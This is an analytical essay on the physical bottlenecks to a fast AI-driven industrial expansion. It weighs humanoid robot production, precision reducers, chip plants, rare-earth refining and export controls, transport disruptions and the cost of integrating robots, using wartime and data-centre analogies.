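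Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would require about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. These requirements are small relative to the world economy, so neither land nor labour looks like a serious obstacle.

The floor-space estimate is optimistic, however. Denain and Rivière base it on the American robot maker Agility's factory, which occupies 70,000 square feet. The factory makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and aims for 10,000 a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target. At the present rate of 500 a year, the same 10 million robots would need about 1.4 billion square feet. A new humanoid line will probably become more productive with practice, and car plants reach similar densities, but the estimate leaves out the time needed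 to improve.

#### Parts

Most robot parts are plentiful. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears in each joint's actuator.

Each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six planetary reducers, for load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, often used in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so each type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times as many as companies made in 2025, but it would leave none of these reducers for other buyers. The next limits are torque sensors and precise position encoders, at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and roller screws, at 1.5 million.

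Better hands could lower the ceiling because they need more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies adopted similar designs, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Finger gears are much smaller than a robot's other gears, so existing suppliers may not be able to make enough of them. Warehouse robots may not need such hands, though, and better software has sometimes made up for a simple gripper.

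Reducers are easier to make than advanced chips because their tolerances are measured in micrometres, not nanometres, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current expansion plans. A surge in demand could plausibly raise output 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. This is the least certain part of the study, because public data on suppliers are scarce and the estimate also relies on a judgement about how quickly Chinese firms would invest.

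#### Output at the end of 2030

In Denain and Rivière's main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027 and manufacturers spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of rapid humanoid production. By the end of 2030, an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids seems clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million seems plausible if suppliers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably simpler hands. Their central estimate for four-legged robots is 8 to 15 million a year. Drone makers, who rely less on special factories, could reach 100 to 200 million a year without hitting especially hard limits.

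The robot total in Binder's model passes 20 million around year four, about a year longer than Denain and Rivière's scenario takes. Binder treats the two results as broadly comparable after allowing for the time needed to open the first robot factories. They agree only if humanoid production is near the upper part of the plausible range and keeps growing. In a real economy, opening those first factories would add time to Binder's timetable.

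The writer Todd gives a much faster estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?*. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year, each weighing about 1,500 kilograms. If they could put half that weight into 80-kilogram robots instead, they would make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it possible in under five years. Todd expects the growth to take much longer without converted car plants, since going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years even if output doubled annually.

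A reader of Todd's essay objected that car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers, and that robots need much finer assembly and calibration than cars. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. The gearbox figures support the first part of the objection, because a car plant can supply steel and floor space but not millions of precision reducers. They don't support a 20-year wait, at least for robots with simple hands. Even Denain and Rivière's 15 million a year is only about 1.5% of Todd's billion.

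### Wartime factories as a guide

Governments have forced factories to expand quickly in the past. Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth in output before and after a sudden rise in demand. In the table, 2× a year means output doubled each year.

| Product | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× a year | 2.8× a year |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
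| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× |
| First-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1× | 1.7× |

In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the yearly multiplier on output rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, and they apply the same factor to robots. Output of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. A similar shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, so output would double every five to seven months, which they round to five to eight. Output of older types, such as arms and drones, would double every 10 to 16 months.

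Synthetic rubber shows the limits of using growth rates to measure speed. Its multiplier, 4.65-fold a year, is the highest in the table, but the industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, despite heavy government spending and wartime urgency. Such fast growth makes little difference to the rest of the economy until output reaches a useful volume. Humanoid robots are at a similar stage, and their output would have to grow about 600-fold to reach 10 million a year.

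These comparisons may understate how fast robot production could grow. A machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, so manufacturers would have more money and stronger reasons to remove obstacles to production. Wartime managers also had no AI to help them design factories or find faults. Ukraine's drone makers started in small workshops instead of waiting for large factories, and reached more than 2 million units a year.

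Wartime comparisons may also make the first doubling look too fast. Wartime governments could order a carmaker to build tanks and could divert steel to it from civilian firms, whereas a robot maker in peacetime has to persuade its suppliers. American industry also had large car plants to convert, but there is no idle industry that makes robot gearboxes. Weapons orders stopped abruptly when the fighting ended, and output fell with them. Private suppliers who remember such collapses have reason to expand cautiously.

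### The data-centre boom as a live test

AI companies have spent 2025 and 2026 trying to buy physical equipment as fast as they can. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), five technology companies now invest more each year, largely in data centres, than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas. Data centres' electricity use rose almost 20% in 2025. Yet the agency's central forecast for 2030 stayed close to its forecast from a year earlier, because shortages of energy equipment and technology limited what the extra money could buy.

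The agency reached a similar conclusion in its next yearly outlook, in November 2026. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports its projection of roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Doubling in about five years means average growth of around 15% a year. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, puts the spending behind this at $4 trillion and identifies grids, rather than AI chips, as the main bottleneck. Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, so doubling their supply is a much smaller job than that of Binder's planner, who must double an entire power industry's output in less time.

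#### Waiting for equipment

Much of the delay is time that orders spend in a queue. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the International Energy Agency's work, lists waits of two to three years for transformers, five years for gas turbines and one to two years for high-end memory chips. A transformer takes only about three months to make, so around 90% of a transformer buyer's wait is time in the queue, which a fully automated economy might shorten quickly.

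The same newsletter expects manufacturers to expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones. A company that starts a plant now might open it just as AI firms cut their orders. Binder's planner does not face this risk. A government could reduce it for companies by guaranteeing purchases, as wartime governments in effect did.

The wait for a grid connection also depends on permits, studies and the construction of power lines, and extra factories would do little to speed up the first two. *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), Eastmoney's report on the IEA's outlook, says that planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would need more power than today's peak demand from all users. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain uses at its peak.

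Some developers try to avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of generators at data centres, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction. Many of these projects need gas turbines, which have the longest wait.

#### Better chips, more demanding buildings

Faster chips can also create shortages elsewhere. The power used by each rack of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and will probably rise another fourfold by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Suppliers will have to make more transformers and power electronics, which convert and control electricity, many of them to new specifications.

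The IEA also lists memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks. Packaging joins processors and memory chips into a single unit, and a processor without it is useless for AI work. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an October trade show named four obstacles to new US computing capacity: power and grids, construction speed, immature technology and funding pressure. Funding pressure contradicts the simplifying assumption that a boom of this kind has unlimited capital.

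The boom shows what the early years of a takeoff might be like, when people still do most of the building, but it is weaker evidence about an economy in which robots build transformer factories.

### Would chip plants be the limit?

Epoch AI estimates, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant, uses an industry projection to put the growth of manufacturing capacity for the most advanced chips at only about 14% a year. Both figures can be right if chip designers are making faster chips and AI companies are taking a larger share of the available silicon. That share can't grow much further once AI companies have most of the silicon.

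The engineer argues that AI would raise the 14% to only 17 or 18%, even with capable humanoid robots. A new plant takes two to four years to build. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on a chip, and it needs 12 to 18 months to deliver one. Sources generally agree that assembling a machine takes four or five months, or seven to nine including setup in the plant. Engineers then have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by running silicon wafers through thousands of steps, finding the faults and trying again. One run can take months, and raising the yield has historically taken one to two years for the most advanced chips.

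AI could analyse each run much faster but can't shorten the run itself. The engineer argues that robots would add little because advanced plants already automate nearly everything except maintenance, where one wrongly fitted seal can cause enormous losses.

These times are a serious obstacle to yearly doubling. The growth forecast is weaker evidence, and the engineer calls it a guess. It covers only the next two to three years, roughly the time needed to build one plant, so it could hardly show much acceleration whatever AI did. The essay also gives ASML's output as about 65 of these machines a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another, so it is a poor basis for judging how far ASML would have to expand.

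The dispute over chip lead times in the comments on Binder's Part 1 concerned the same problem. The commenter who doubted that extra spending would be enough expected fairly fast industrial growth, but thought that doubling the output of advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder replied that the calculation was about an economy already arranged for growth, and that chips were too small a part of its capital to hold it back even if they cost much more than expected. The commenter was not persuaded, and thought chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling, if not the first, and might soon hold back AI companies more than energy or funding.

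Another reader suggested separating the most advanced chips from the rest, because lithography machines might be hard to multiply while plants for older designs could expand quickly. A third thought the memory shortage showed what happens when demand suddenly accelerates. Binder remained sceptical after working on the transition model but agreed that the problem might be hidden inside a larger industry.

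The length of the first doubling depends heavily on how many advanced chips an automated worker needs. Binder's central estimate is that one server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers, so replacing 100 million people would take about 6 million chips. If each worker needs 100 times as much computing, which is within Carlsmith's range, it would take about 600 million. Chip plants would then probably delay the first doubling, unless AI developers found ways to do the same work with far fewer chips.

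## How quickly can mining, refining and transport expand?

Chip plants need very pure gallium and robots need magnets, so both depend on refineries. Rare earth magnets are a good test of how quickly such supplies can grow. The magnet industry is tiny compared with the carmakers and electronics firms that rely on it. China, the main supplier, restricted exports in 2010 and 2025, and both episodes show how buyers responded and how long they took.

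### From discovery to a working mine

The average new mine now opens about 18 years after geologists find the deposit, up from about 12 in the 2000s, according to the newsletter article *Let's get critical*. In the United States, it takes closer to 30 years. Mines take this long mainly because explorers have already found most of the shallow deposits, governments require more permits than they used to, and small exploration companies struggle to raise money. Construction is rarely the main cause of the delay.

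Permitting times vary widely. In Mining Digital's *Davos*, Saudi Arabia's mining minister, Bandar Alkhorayef, says a permit takes 30 to 90 days in Saudi Arabia and up to a decade in Canada. He is courting mining companies, so he has an interest in that comparison. Still, a government that wanted mines badly enough could probably cut years from the process without any new technology.

A mine also takes time to reach full output after it opens. According to Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, Brazil's Serra Verde mine has produced all four magnet rare earths since 2024 and is the only significant source of the heavy ones outside Asia. It produced about 2,000 tonnes of rare earth oxides in 2025, according to a table in the trade magazine Light Metal Age. Its owners aim to produce 6,400 tonnes a year by the end of 2027.

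### Why separation is slow

At the refinery, workers first crack the concentrate, which means heating it with strong acid or alkali until the rare earths will dissolve. To separate the elements, they stir the solution with an oily solvent, and one element moves into the oil slightly more readily than its neighbour. The two liquids settle into layers, each flows to another tank, and the process repeats.

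Suppose one round multiplies the ratio of two elements by β. Splitting an equal mixture into two products, each 99.9% pure, then takes at least this many rounds:

N = ln(999²) / ln β

N is about 34 if β is 1.5, a plausible figure for close neighbours, and about 15 if β is 2.5. These are minimums for a plant that never draws off any product. A working plant needs more rounds, and another chain of tanks for each extra element, so a full separation plant can have hundreds of tanks.

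Such a chain of tanks responds slowly to adjustment. If 100 tanks each hold two hours' worth of liquid (an invented figure), a change at one end takes more than eight days to reach the other. Forty rounds of adjusting and waiting would take most of a year. A good simulation, which AI might help build, would reduce the number of rounds, but it needs measurements of how each element divides between the two liquids under many conditions. The IEA lists this equilibrium data among the knowledge that producers outside China lack.

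Existing rare-earth refineries have taken years to ramp up production. The Australian company Lynas made its first products in Malaysia in early 2013 and took about four years to reach roughly 5,000 tonnes a year of neodymium and praseodymium, the two light magnet metals. MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, began separating the same metals in 2023 and made about 1,300 tonnes in 2024, around a fifth of the plant's design rate. Binder's fast scenario cuts start-up times to about a third. A four-year ramp-up would then still take about 16 months, longer than the four to eight months in which Binder expects an optimised economy to double.

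### Metal, magnets and money

After separation, electrolysis turns the oxide into metal, which magnet makers alloy, powder, press and sinter. They can halve the dysprosium in a magnet by coating the finished piece with it and heating the piece, so that the dysprosium spreads along the boundaries between the grains, where it is most effective. Patents cover much of this technique. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), only one firm outside China sells the equipment, with a longer wait and at a price reportedly more than ten times that of Chinese equipment.

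A producer that owns the equipment still has to adjust the process until the material has few enough defects to pass certification, which the IEA describes as often time-consuming. People learn how to do this by running a plant, so a country's first plant takes much longer to get right than its tenth.

Financing also adds delay. Customers usually want evidence that a process works before they sign a long-term contract, but the developer has to spend heavily to produce that evidence. The IEA estimates that refineries outside the leading country cost from 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Earlier price collapses give investors another good reason to wait.

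### Where the capacity is

In 2024, China's lead was wider at each successive step from mine to magnet. The table gives the IEA's figures for magnet rare earths. The last column shows the share of 2035 demand outside China that existing operations elsewhere could meet, including their planned expansions.

| Stage | China's share of output, 2024 | Existing and announced projects elsewhere by 2035 | Share of demand covered |
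|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | just over 50,000 tonnes | about 50% |
| Refining | 91% | under 40,000 tonnes | about 25% |
| Magnets | 94% | about 18,000 tonnes | well below 20% |

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of supply-chain chokepoints, Akimitsu (2026) measures how unevenly reserves, mining and refining are distributed among countries. For every mineral with reported reserves, reserves are the least concentrated of the three and refining is the most. Geology therefore does not explain the concentration of mining and refining, and countries could build capacity elsewhere if they chose to.

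Rare earth refining has slowly begun to spread beyond the leading supplier, whose share fell from more than 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to Enlit World's report on the IEA's findings. Unless total output shrank, refining elsewhere must have grown by at least half in two years, or about 22% a year. That is fast for a heavy industry but much slower than doubling every year, and it started from a very small base. For the other minerals that the IEA tracks, by contrast, the top country's average share of refining rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

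Copper supply is limited by mining rather than refining. China raised its share of the world's copper smelting capacity from about 15% in 2005 to 50% in 2025, and smelters can now process more ore than miners supply. Miners normally pay smelters a fee to treat their concentrate, but the benchmark fee fell to zero in 2026, and on the spot market smelters have in effect been paying miners since 2024. Smelters outside China run at less than 70% of capacity. The IEA still projects that copper supply will fall 25% short of demand in 2035, because too few mines are on the way. Expanding only mining or only refining would therefore leave a shortage of one of the two metals, because copper needs more mining capacity and rare earths need more refining capacity.

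### What happened when China cut supply

#### 2010

China cut its rare-earth export quotas by about 40% in 2010, and shipments to Japan stopped for about two months during a dispute over a collision at sea. Prices of neodymium and dysprosium rose roughly tenfold by the middle of 2011, then lost most of that gain over the next couple of years. Japanese firms used less, which eventually led to the 30% fall in Japan's demand. The World Trade Organization ruled against the quotas in 2014, and China dropped them the following year.

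New supply fared worst. The American company Molycorp spent heavily to reopen the Mountain Pass mine, but prices collapsed before it was profitable, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2015. China's share of sintered magnet production rose from about 50% in 2005 to 94% in 2024. The shock led users to redesign their products but ended too soon to pay for a lasting industry outside China.

#### 2025 and 2026

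In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers temporarily cut production or closed plants. Volumes recovered over the following months, too short a time for any new refinery to open, because Chinese officials granted licences.

Prices have stayed apart since. Dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA. The gap has attracted some investment, but investors also have to consider that a single diplomatic agreement could close it.

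In October 2025 China announced wider export controls, covering five more rare earth elements and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. It suspended them for a year in November and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) describes continuing talks on a broader trade deal. The licensing requirements from April 2025 remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). They have become less burdensome because China now issues general licences to selected exporters, according to the US Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (2026).

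Diplomacy and licensing therefore restored most of the supply within months in both episodes. Redesign took years, and new plants came last. An older case suggests that restrictions on know-how eventually fail. England banned exports of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but *Explosive growth from AI automation* describes how smugglers moved both abroad from the 1780s until Parliament abandoned the bans in the 1840s. That took about sixty years, which is slow compared with a forecast of yearly doubling.

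#### Robot makers

Tesla had to apply for licences for the magnets in its Optimus robot. Chinese officials wanted an assurance that the material had no military use, and a licence could take from a few weeks to several months, according to Ferra.ru's *Производство роботов Tesla Optimus замедлилось из-за ограничений Китая* (2025), a Russian report based on Reuters. Better robots, more money or cleverer engineers would not have shortened the wait.

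The dispute has since extended to robots. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban* that after the United States banned imports of Chinese robots, China threatened to retaliate, with rare earths as one source of pressure. From 29 December 2026, China will require export licences for large legged and wheeled robots, complete robot joints and some robot software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026). A foreign manufacturer that avoided the magnet problem by buying finished Chinese joints may lose that option.

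### How much would a robot boom need?

A humanoid robot contains 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnets. Alden estimates that these contain 0.57 to 1.3 kilograms of neodymium and praseodymium and 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium, a heavy rare earth. Electric cars need magnets that tolerate more heat, so one car uses as much heavy rare earth as about 1.2 robots. Carmakers already use about 31% of the world's supply of heavy rare earths.

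| Humanoids made per year | Share of present heavy rare earth supply | Share of present neodymium and praseodymium supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 12% | about 10% |
| 100 million | about 120% | about 105% |
| 1 billion | about 12 times | more than 10 times |

The first row follows Alden's figures and the others scale them up. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million robots a year plausible by 2030. At that rate, rare earths would be a manageable problem for the world as a whole, but not for a country that China refuses to supply. Refineries outside China make about 7.8 million kilograms of neodymium and praseodymium a year, enough for fewer than 9 million robots if no other industry bought any. At Todd's billion robots a year, the whole supply chain would have to grow more than tenfold.

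Redesign could reduce these figures substantially. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but Binder notes that they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets. Even so, Alden estimates that a motor designed around them needs to be only about 30% heavier to produce the same torque. The extra weight is acceptable in a robot's hip but awkward in a finger. Motors without magnets suit robots badly because they draw current and heat up whenever a joint holds still. They work well in cars, though, and carmakers that switched to them would leave more magnets for robots.

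A third way to save magnets is to use more gearing, which lets a smaller motor do the same work. Alden argues that the precision gears this requires do not limit Western robot makers, but Denain and Rivière found that these gears were the scarcest parts. If Denain and Rivière are right, designers who save magnets this way will face a shortage of gears instead.

### Transport

Steady transport delays slow a growing economy only slightly. In the one-sector formula from Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, if capital would otherwise grow at a rate of 0.80 a year, taking a month to ship every machine lowers the growth rate to about 0.75. Taking two months, as might happen if port congestion doubled the shipping time, lowers it to about 0.71.

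Interruptions do more harm, partly because they affect industries that seem unrelated to the blocked route. When war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the most visible loss was oil. But about half of the world's seaborne sulphur also passes through the strait, and refiners use sulphuric acid made from it to process copper, lithium, cobalt, nickel and rare earths. With sulphur short, China curbed its acid exports in May. For some minerals, acid became a larger cost than energy, according to the IEA. Several aluminium smelters in the region also cut production, in an already tight market.

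Few people planning a magnet plant would have expected disruption in a Persian Gulf strait to affect it. The port congestion of 2021 spread in a similar way. Akimitsu cites research by Bai and colleagues, who attribute that year's surge in inflation largely to disruption at shipping chokepoints. In both cases the ships, cargo and customers existed, and more factories would not have helped.

An automated economy might be less limited by transport, since it could build plants next to mines and move less material. In the first years of a boom, however, it would still depend on today's sites and routes.

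### Is a small share of cost a good guide?

Binder argues that even expensive mining barely slows growth, because mining is about 1% of US output. That figure understates mining's importance in an economy devoted to building machines, which buys far more metal than one that mainly provides services. An appendix to Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts mining at roughly 4% of the supply chain for investment goods. Binder's conclusion still holds, because the calculation behind it already uses the full supply chain.

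Evidence on prices supports Binder. According to the IEA, rare earths make up about 40% of the cost of a magnet, but tripling their price would add just 0.1% to the cost of a car. Copper matters more in electrical equipment. It makes up 10 to 15% of the price of a transformer, so tripling the price of copper would add 20 to 30%.

A model's assumptions can build in the same conclusion. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) adds a fixed factor, such as the rare earths in chips, to a model of an automating economy and finds that long-run prospects get worse. The paper gives everything other than the fixed factor a constant share of output. If that share is 99%, doubling all the other inputs raises output by a factor of 1.986, only slightly less than if there were no fixed factor. The constant share amounts to assuming that producers can always use a little less of the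 scarce material, which a carmaker with no magnets in April 2025 could not do.

Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing the input altogether rather than paying more for it. Cost shares are a good guide when buyers can get more of an input in time by paying more. This is usually true of iron and aluminium, since ore is plentiful and many countries process it. It isn't true of dysprosium over a year or two, though it might be over ten.

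#### The pipeline problem

How far ahead companies must plan new mines depends on the growth rate. If output grows steadily and each new mine takes T years from the first decision to full production, the capacity planned or under construction must always be (1 + yearly growth)^T − 1 times the capacity already in use, ignoring the replacement of exhausted mines.

| Years from decision to full output | At 3% growth a year | If output doubles every year |
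|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 31 |
| 18 | 0.70 | about 262,000 |

The 18-year process of opening a mine is far too slow for an economy that doubles yearly. But most of that time goes to exploration, paperwork and fundraising, and an automated economy with willing governments might cut the total to two or three years. It would then need several times its existing mining capacity under construction at once. Mining is a small share of the economy, so this would still be affordable, which helps the case for fast takeoff.

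The difficulty comes at the start, before anyone has begun those projects, because existing mines have limited spare capacity. Federal Reserve data that Binder uses put US mining at 85% of capacity, so running at full capacity would add about 18% to output. Binder's argument for nonstop operation probably assumes too much for mining. It relies on average weekly hours, which are 46 in mining, but that is how long a miner works, and many large mines already run day and night.

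Stockpiles could cover part of the gap. If a country held a year's worth of rare earths at present rates of use, its suppliers kept delivering at the present rate, and demand doubled every year, the stock would cover the extra demand for about 17 months. A refinery that had already been built would need roughly that long to ramp up if AI cut a four-year ramp-up to a third of its length.

The IEA estimates that supplying all magnet rare earth demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over the next decade, under 1% of the value of the yearly production that full export controls would put at risk. Governments and companies have known about the risk since 2010, but the projects they have announced would make magnets from only about a third of the expected rare earth output of mines outside China.

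## How much of robot deployment is systems integration?

European law classes a bare robot arm as "partly completed machinery", because the arm cannot do any particular job until it has a tool and a place to work. Systems integrators supply the rest. Some manufacturers employ their own integrators, but many are small independent firms that specialise in one process, such as welding or painting. A factory owner typically orders a whole working cell and accepts it once it makes good parts at the agreed speed.

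### From order to accepted production

The integrator starts by studying how people do the job now. Engineers time each movement, measure how much the parts vary and note how they arrive, since a robot may struggle with a part that a worker can easily pick from a bin. The robot also has to keep up with the line. If a car leaves the line every 60 seconds and the robot needs 50 to fetch, place and release a part, only ten seconds remain for a second attempt.

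Integrators then need a gripper and fixtures, which are frames that hold each part in exactly the same position. A conventionally programmed robot repeats one motion precisely, so it misses a part that has shifted by a few millimetres. Integrators often design this tooling for a single product, have a workshop machine it, and rework it after trying it on real parts.

Safety requirements shape the layout of a robot cell. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has a separate part for complete cells, and the integrator must list the ways a cell could hurt someone and reduce each risk. Many cells use a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when a person breaks one. Designers assume that people approach at 1.6 metres a second, so if the robot takes half a second to stop, the curtain has to stand at least 0.8 metres from the danger, plus a margin for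 an outstretched hand. A heavier or faster robot takes longer to stop and needs more floor space, even with a better controller.

The cell must also exchange signals with the machines on either side and with the database that tracks each product. Integrators usually build the cell in their own workshop and test it with the customer's parts, then take it apart, ship it, and rebuild and retest it in the factory. During ramp-up they fix problems that appear at full speed. After that, someone has to replace worn grippers, recalibrate cameras and adapt the cell to new products.

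Systems integration can take several months, according to *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024). In one project it describes, the site changed between design and installation, and the integrator found a pole in the robot's path. Manufacturers interviewed for *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) complained of long ramp-ups, in which they and their integrators repeatedly adjusted a line until it worked. Several also said there were too few integrators. One company brought the work in-house to avoid depending on them and made several mistakes while learning.

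### What the rest of the cell costs

People in the industry often say that a finished installation costs three times as much as the robot. The multiple goes back to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association whose sales figures cover only the robots. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, adding software, peripheral equipment and engineering would triple the market to $32 billion. That implies robot sales of a little under $11 billion, about what the industry sold in 2014, so the multiple is at least a decade old. The value of yearly installations has since reached a record $16.7 billion, according to All About Industries' *Five IFR trends*, or around $30,000 a robot.

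Other multiples cover different costs. *Why Purchase Price Is Just the Starting Point*, a supplier's blog post, gives a multiple of two to four for tooling, safety equipment and peripherals, before engineering costs. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* reports that integration sometimes costs four to five times as much as the hardware. The table applies each multiple to a $30,000 robot.

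| Origin of the figure | What it covers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Models Matter* (2026) | A robot with learned skills and no custom cell | about $60,000 |
| Supplier's blog post | Robot, tooling, safety equipment and peripherals | $60,000–120,000 |
| IFR multiple | Robot, software, peripherals and engineering | $90,000 |
| *Enabling Digitalization* | Robot and integration in expensive projects | $150,000–180,000 |

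This is weak evidence. The IFR's multiple is a rule of thumb for a whole market, the blog post gives no source, and *Enabling Digitalization* takes its figure from an earlier publication. Individual projects also vary widely. One aerospace company paid $400,000 for a system built around a $100,000 robot, even after saving money by sharing the engineering work. The robot probably accounts for a sixth to a half of the cost of most installations, but these figures give little indication of how much of the rest is engineers' time.

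The cheapest entry in the table is a robot that needed little integration. *Models Matter* describes an arm trained to do work that involves pressing and fitting parts together. Mounts, safety documents and consumables added a third to the arm's price, and it needed no vision system or custom tooling. Working around the clock, the arm did about 75% of what a person does in an eight-hour shift, or about a quarter of human speed. At twice the cost and a quarter of the speed, the six-week payback of a $30,000 robot becomes about 11 months, which is still an attractive investment.

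Integration costs would also do little to slow an economy that copies itself. Binder's estimates include no separate charge for installing robots. If integration tripled the cost of a robot, Binder's growth rate at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to roughly 0.71, judging by Binder's test of a tenfold cost increase, and the doubling time would rise by about a month.

Idle equipment slows growth more. If integrators take an extra six months to get each new factory running and all its equipment sits idle until then, a growth rate of 0.80 falls to 0.59, as it would with any other six-month lag. If only a fifth of new capital has to wait, the rate falls to about 0.74. Integration delays therefore matter most where one unfinished cell keeps a whole line from starting.

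### Who uses robots

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the number in use rose 9% to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate, the number in use doubles about every eight years. The federation credits easier programming and integration with lowering the cost of deployment, but it expects yearly installations to grow to only 806,000 by 2029, so it evidently does not expect better AI to produce a boom within three years.

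China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%, and the United States came second with almost 38,500. The world average is now 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). South Korea has 1,066 per 10,000 and Germany has 469.

Most of these robots work in a few industries. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics, car, and metal and machinery firms accounted for 72% of China's installations. IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) reports preliminary figures showing that car makers installed 13,500 of the 38,000 robots installed in the United States. These industries make large numbers of nearly identical products, which spreads the cost of integration over many units. If integration costs $60,000, it adds six cents per part in a run of a million, but $12 per part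 in a run of 5,000.

In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2016 to 2018, only about 2% of firms used robots, but those firms employed about 16% of workers, so the average user was about eight times the size of the average firm. Firms without robots most often said the technology did not apply to their business, and many others cited cost.

"Not applicable" can mean that a firm has no work for a robot, as in many law offices, or that nobody sells a suitable robot at a price that makes sense for short production runs. Better AI would change the second kind of answer. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI for robots, found that cost remains a barrier for smaller firms and that the field lacks shared standards for fitting new systems into existing plants. Some suppliers are responding. IFR's *Editorial WR 2025 Industrial Robots*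 (2025) describes new controllers with open interfaces that let customers use common programming languages and choose their own software.

Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a related pattern in census data on American factories. Places with far more robots than expected from their industries and workforce also tend to have more integrators. Integrators may encourage firms to buy robots, or they may set up where the customers are. Either explanation fits the complaint that other places have too few integrators.

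### Three roll-outs

#### Amazon's warehouses

Transport is one of the easier jobs to automate, and it leads the market for professional service robots, with 117,000 of the almost 250,000 sold in 2025. Amazon, the largest user, bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 for $775 million. Kiva's robots carried shelves to workers, who picked out the items. The technology was already in commercial use, but Amazon took two more years to put 15,000 robots into its own warehouses. It had 200,000 by mid-2019 and a million by mid-2025, at more than 300 sites. The fleet doubled about every 14 months until mid-2019 and about every two and a half years after that.

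Amazon could expand this quickly because it designed the buildings around the machines. The robots follow coded markers on a smooth floor that people normally keep off, so they rarely encounter anything unexpected. Picking single items out of a crowded bin took much longer to automate. Amazon showed an arm for this in 2022, and in 2025 introduced one with touch sensing that could handle about 75% of the types of items in its warehouses, leaving the rest to people or other machines.

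#### Humanoids in car plants

Car makers hope humanoid robots can take over workstations designed for people, so that the workstations don't have to be rebuilt. In January 2024, BMW agreed to test robots from the American company Figure. Figure reported in late 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, or about one part every 50 seconds. The work lasted about 11 months, so even if a single robot did it all, it averaged only a little over five hours per working day.

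BMW considers this pilot a success and has moved on to Leipzig, according to a company press release (Torka, *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*). There it uses a different robot, AEON, which weighs 60 kilograms and rolls on wheels at the ends of its legs. Its jobs include delivering materials to the line (BMW Group, *Humanoid robot in Leipzig*). More than two years after the first agreement, BMW was still running pilots.

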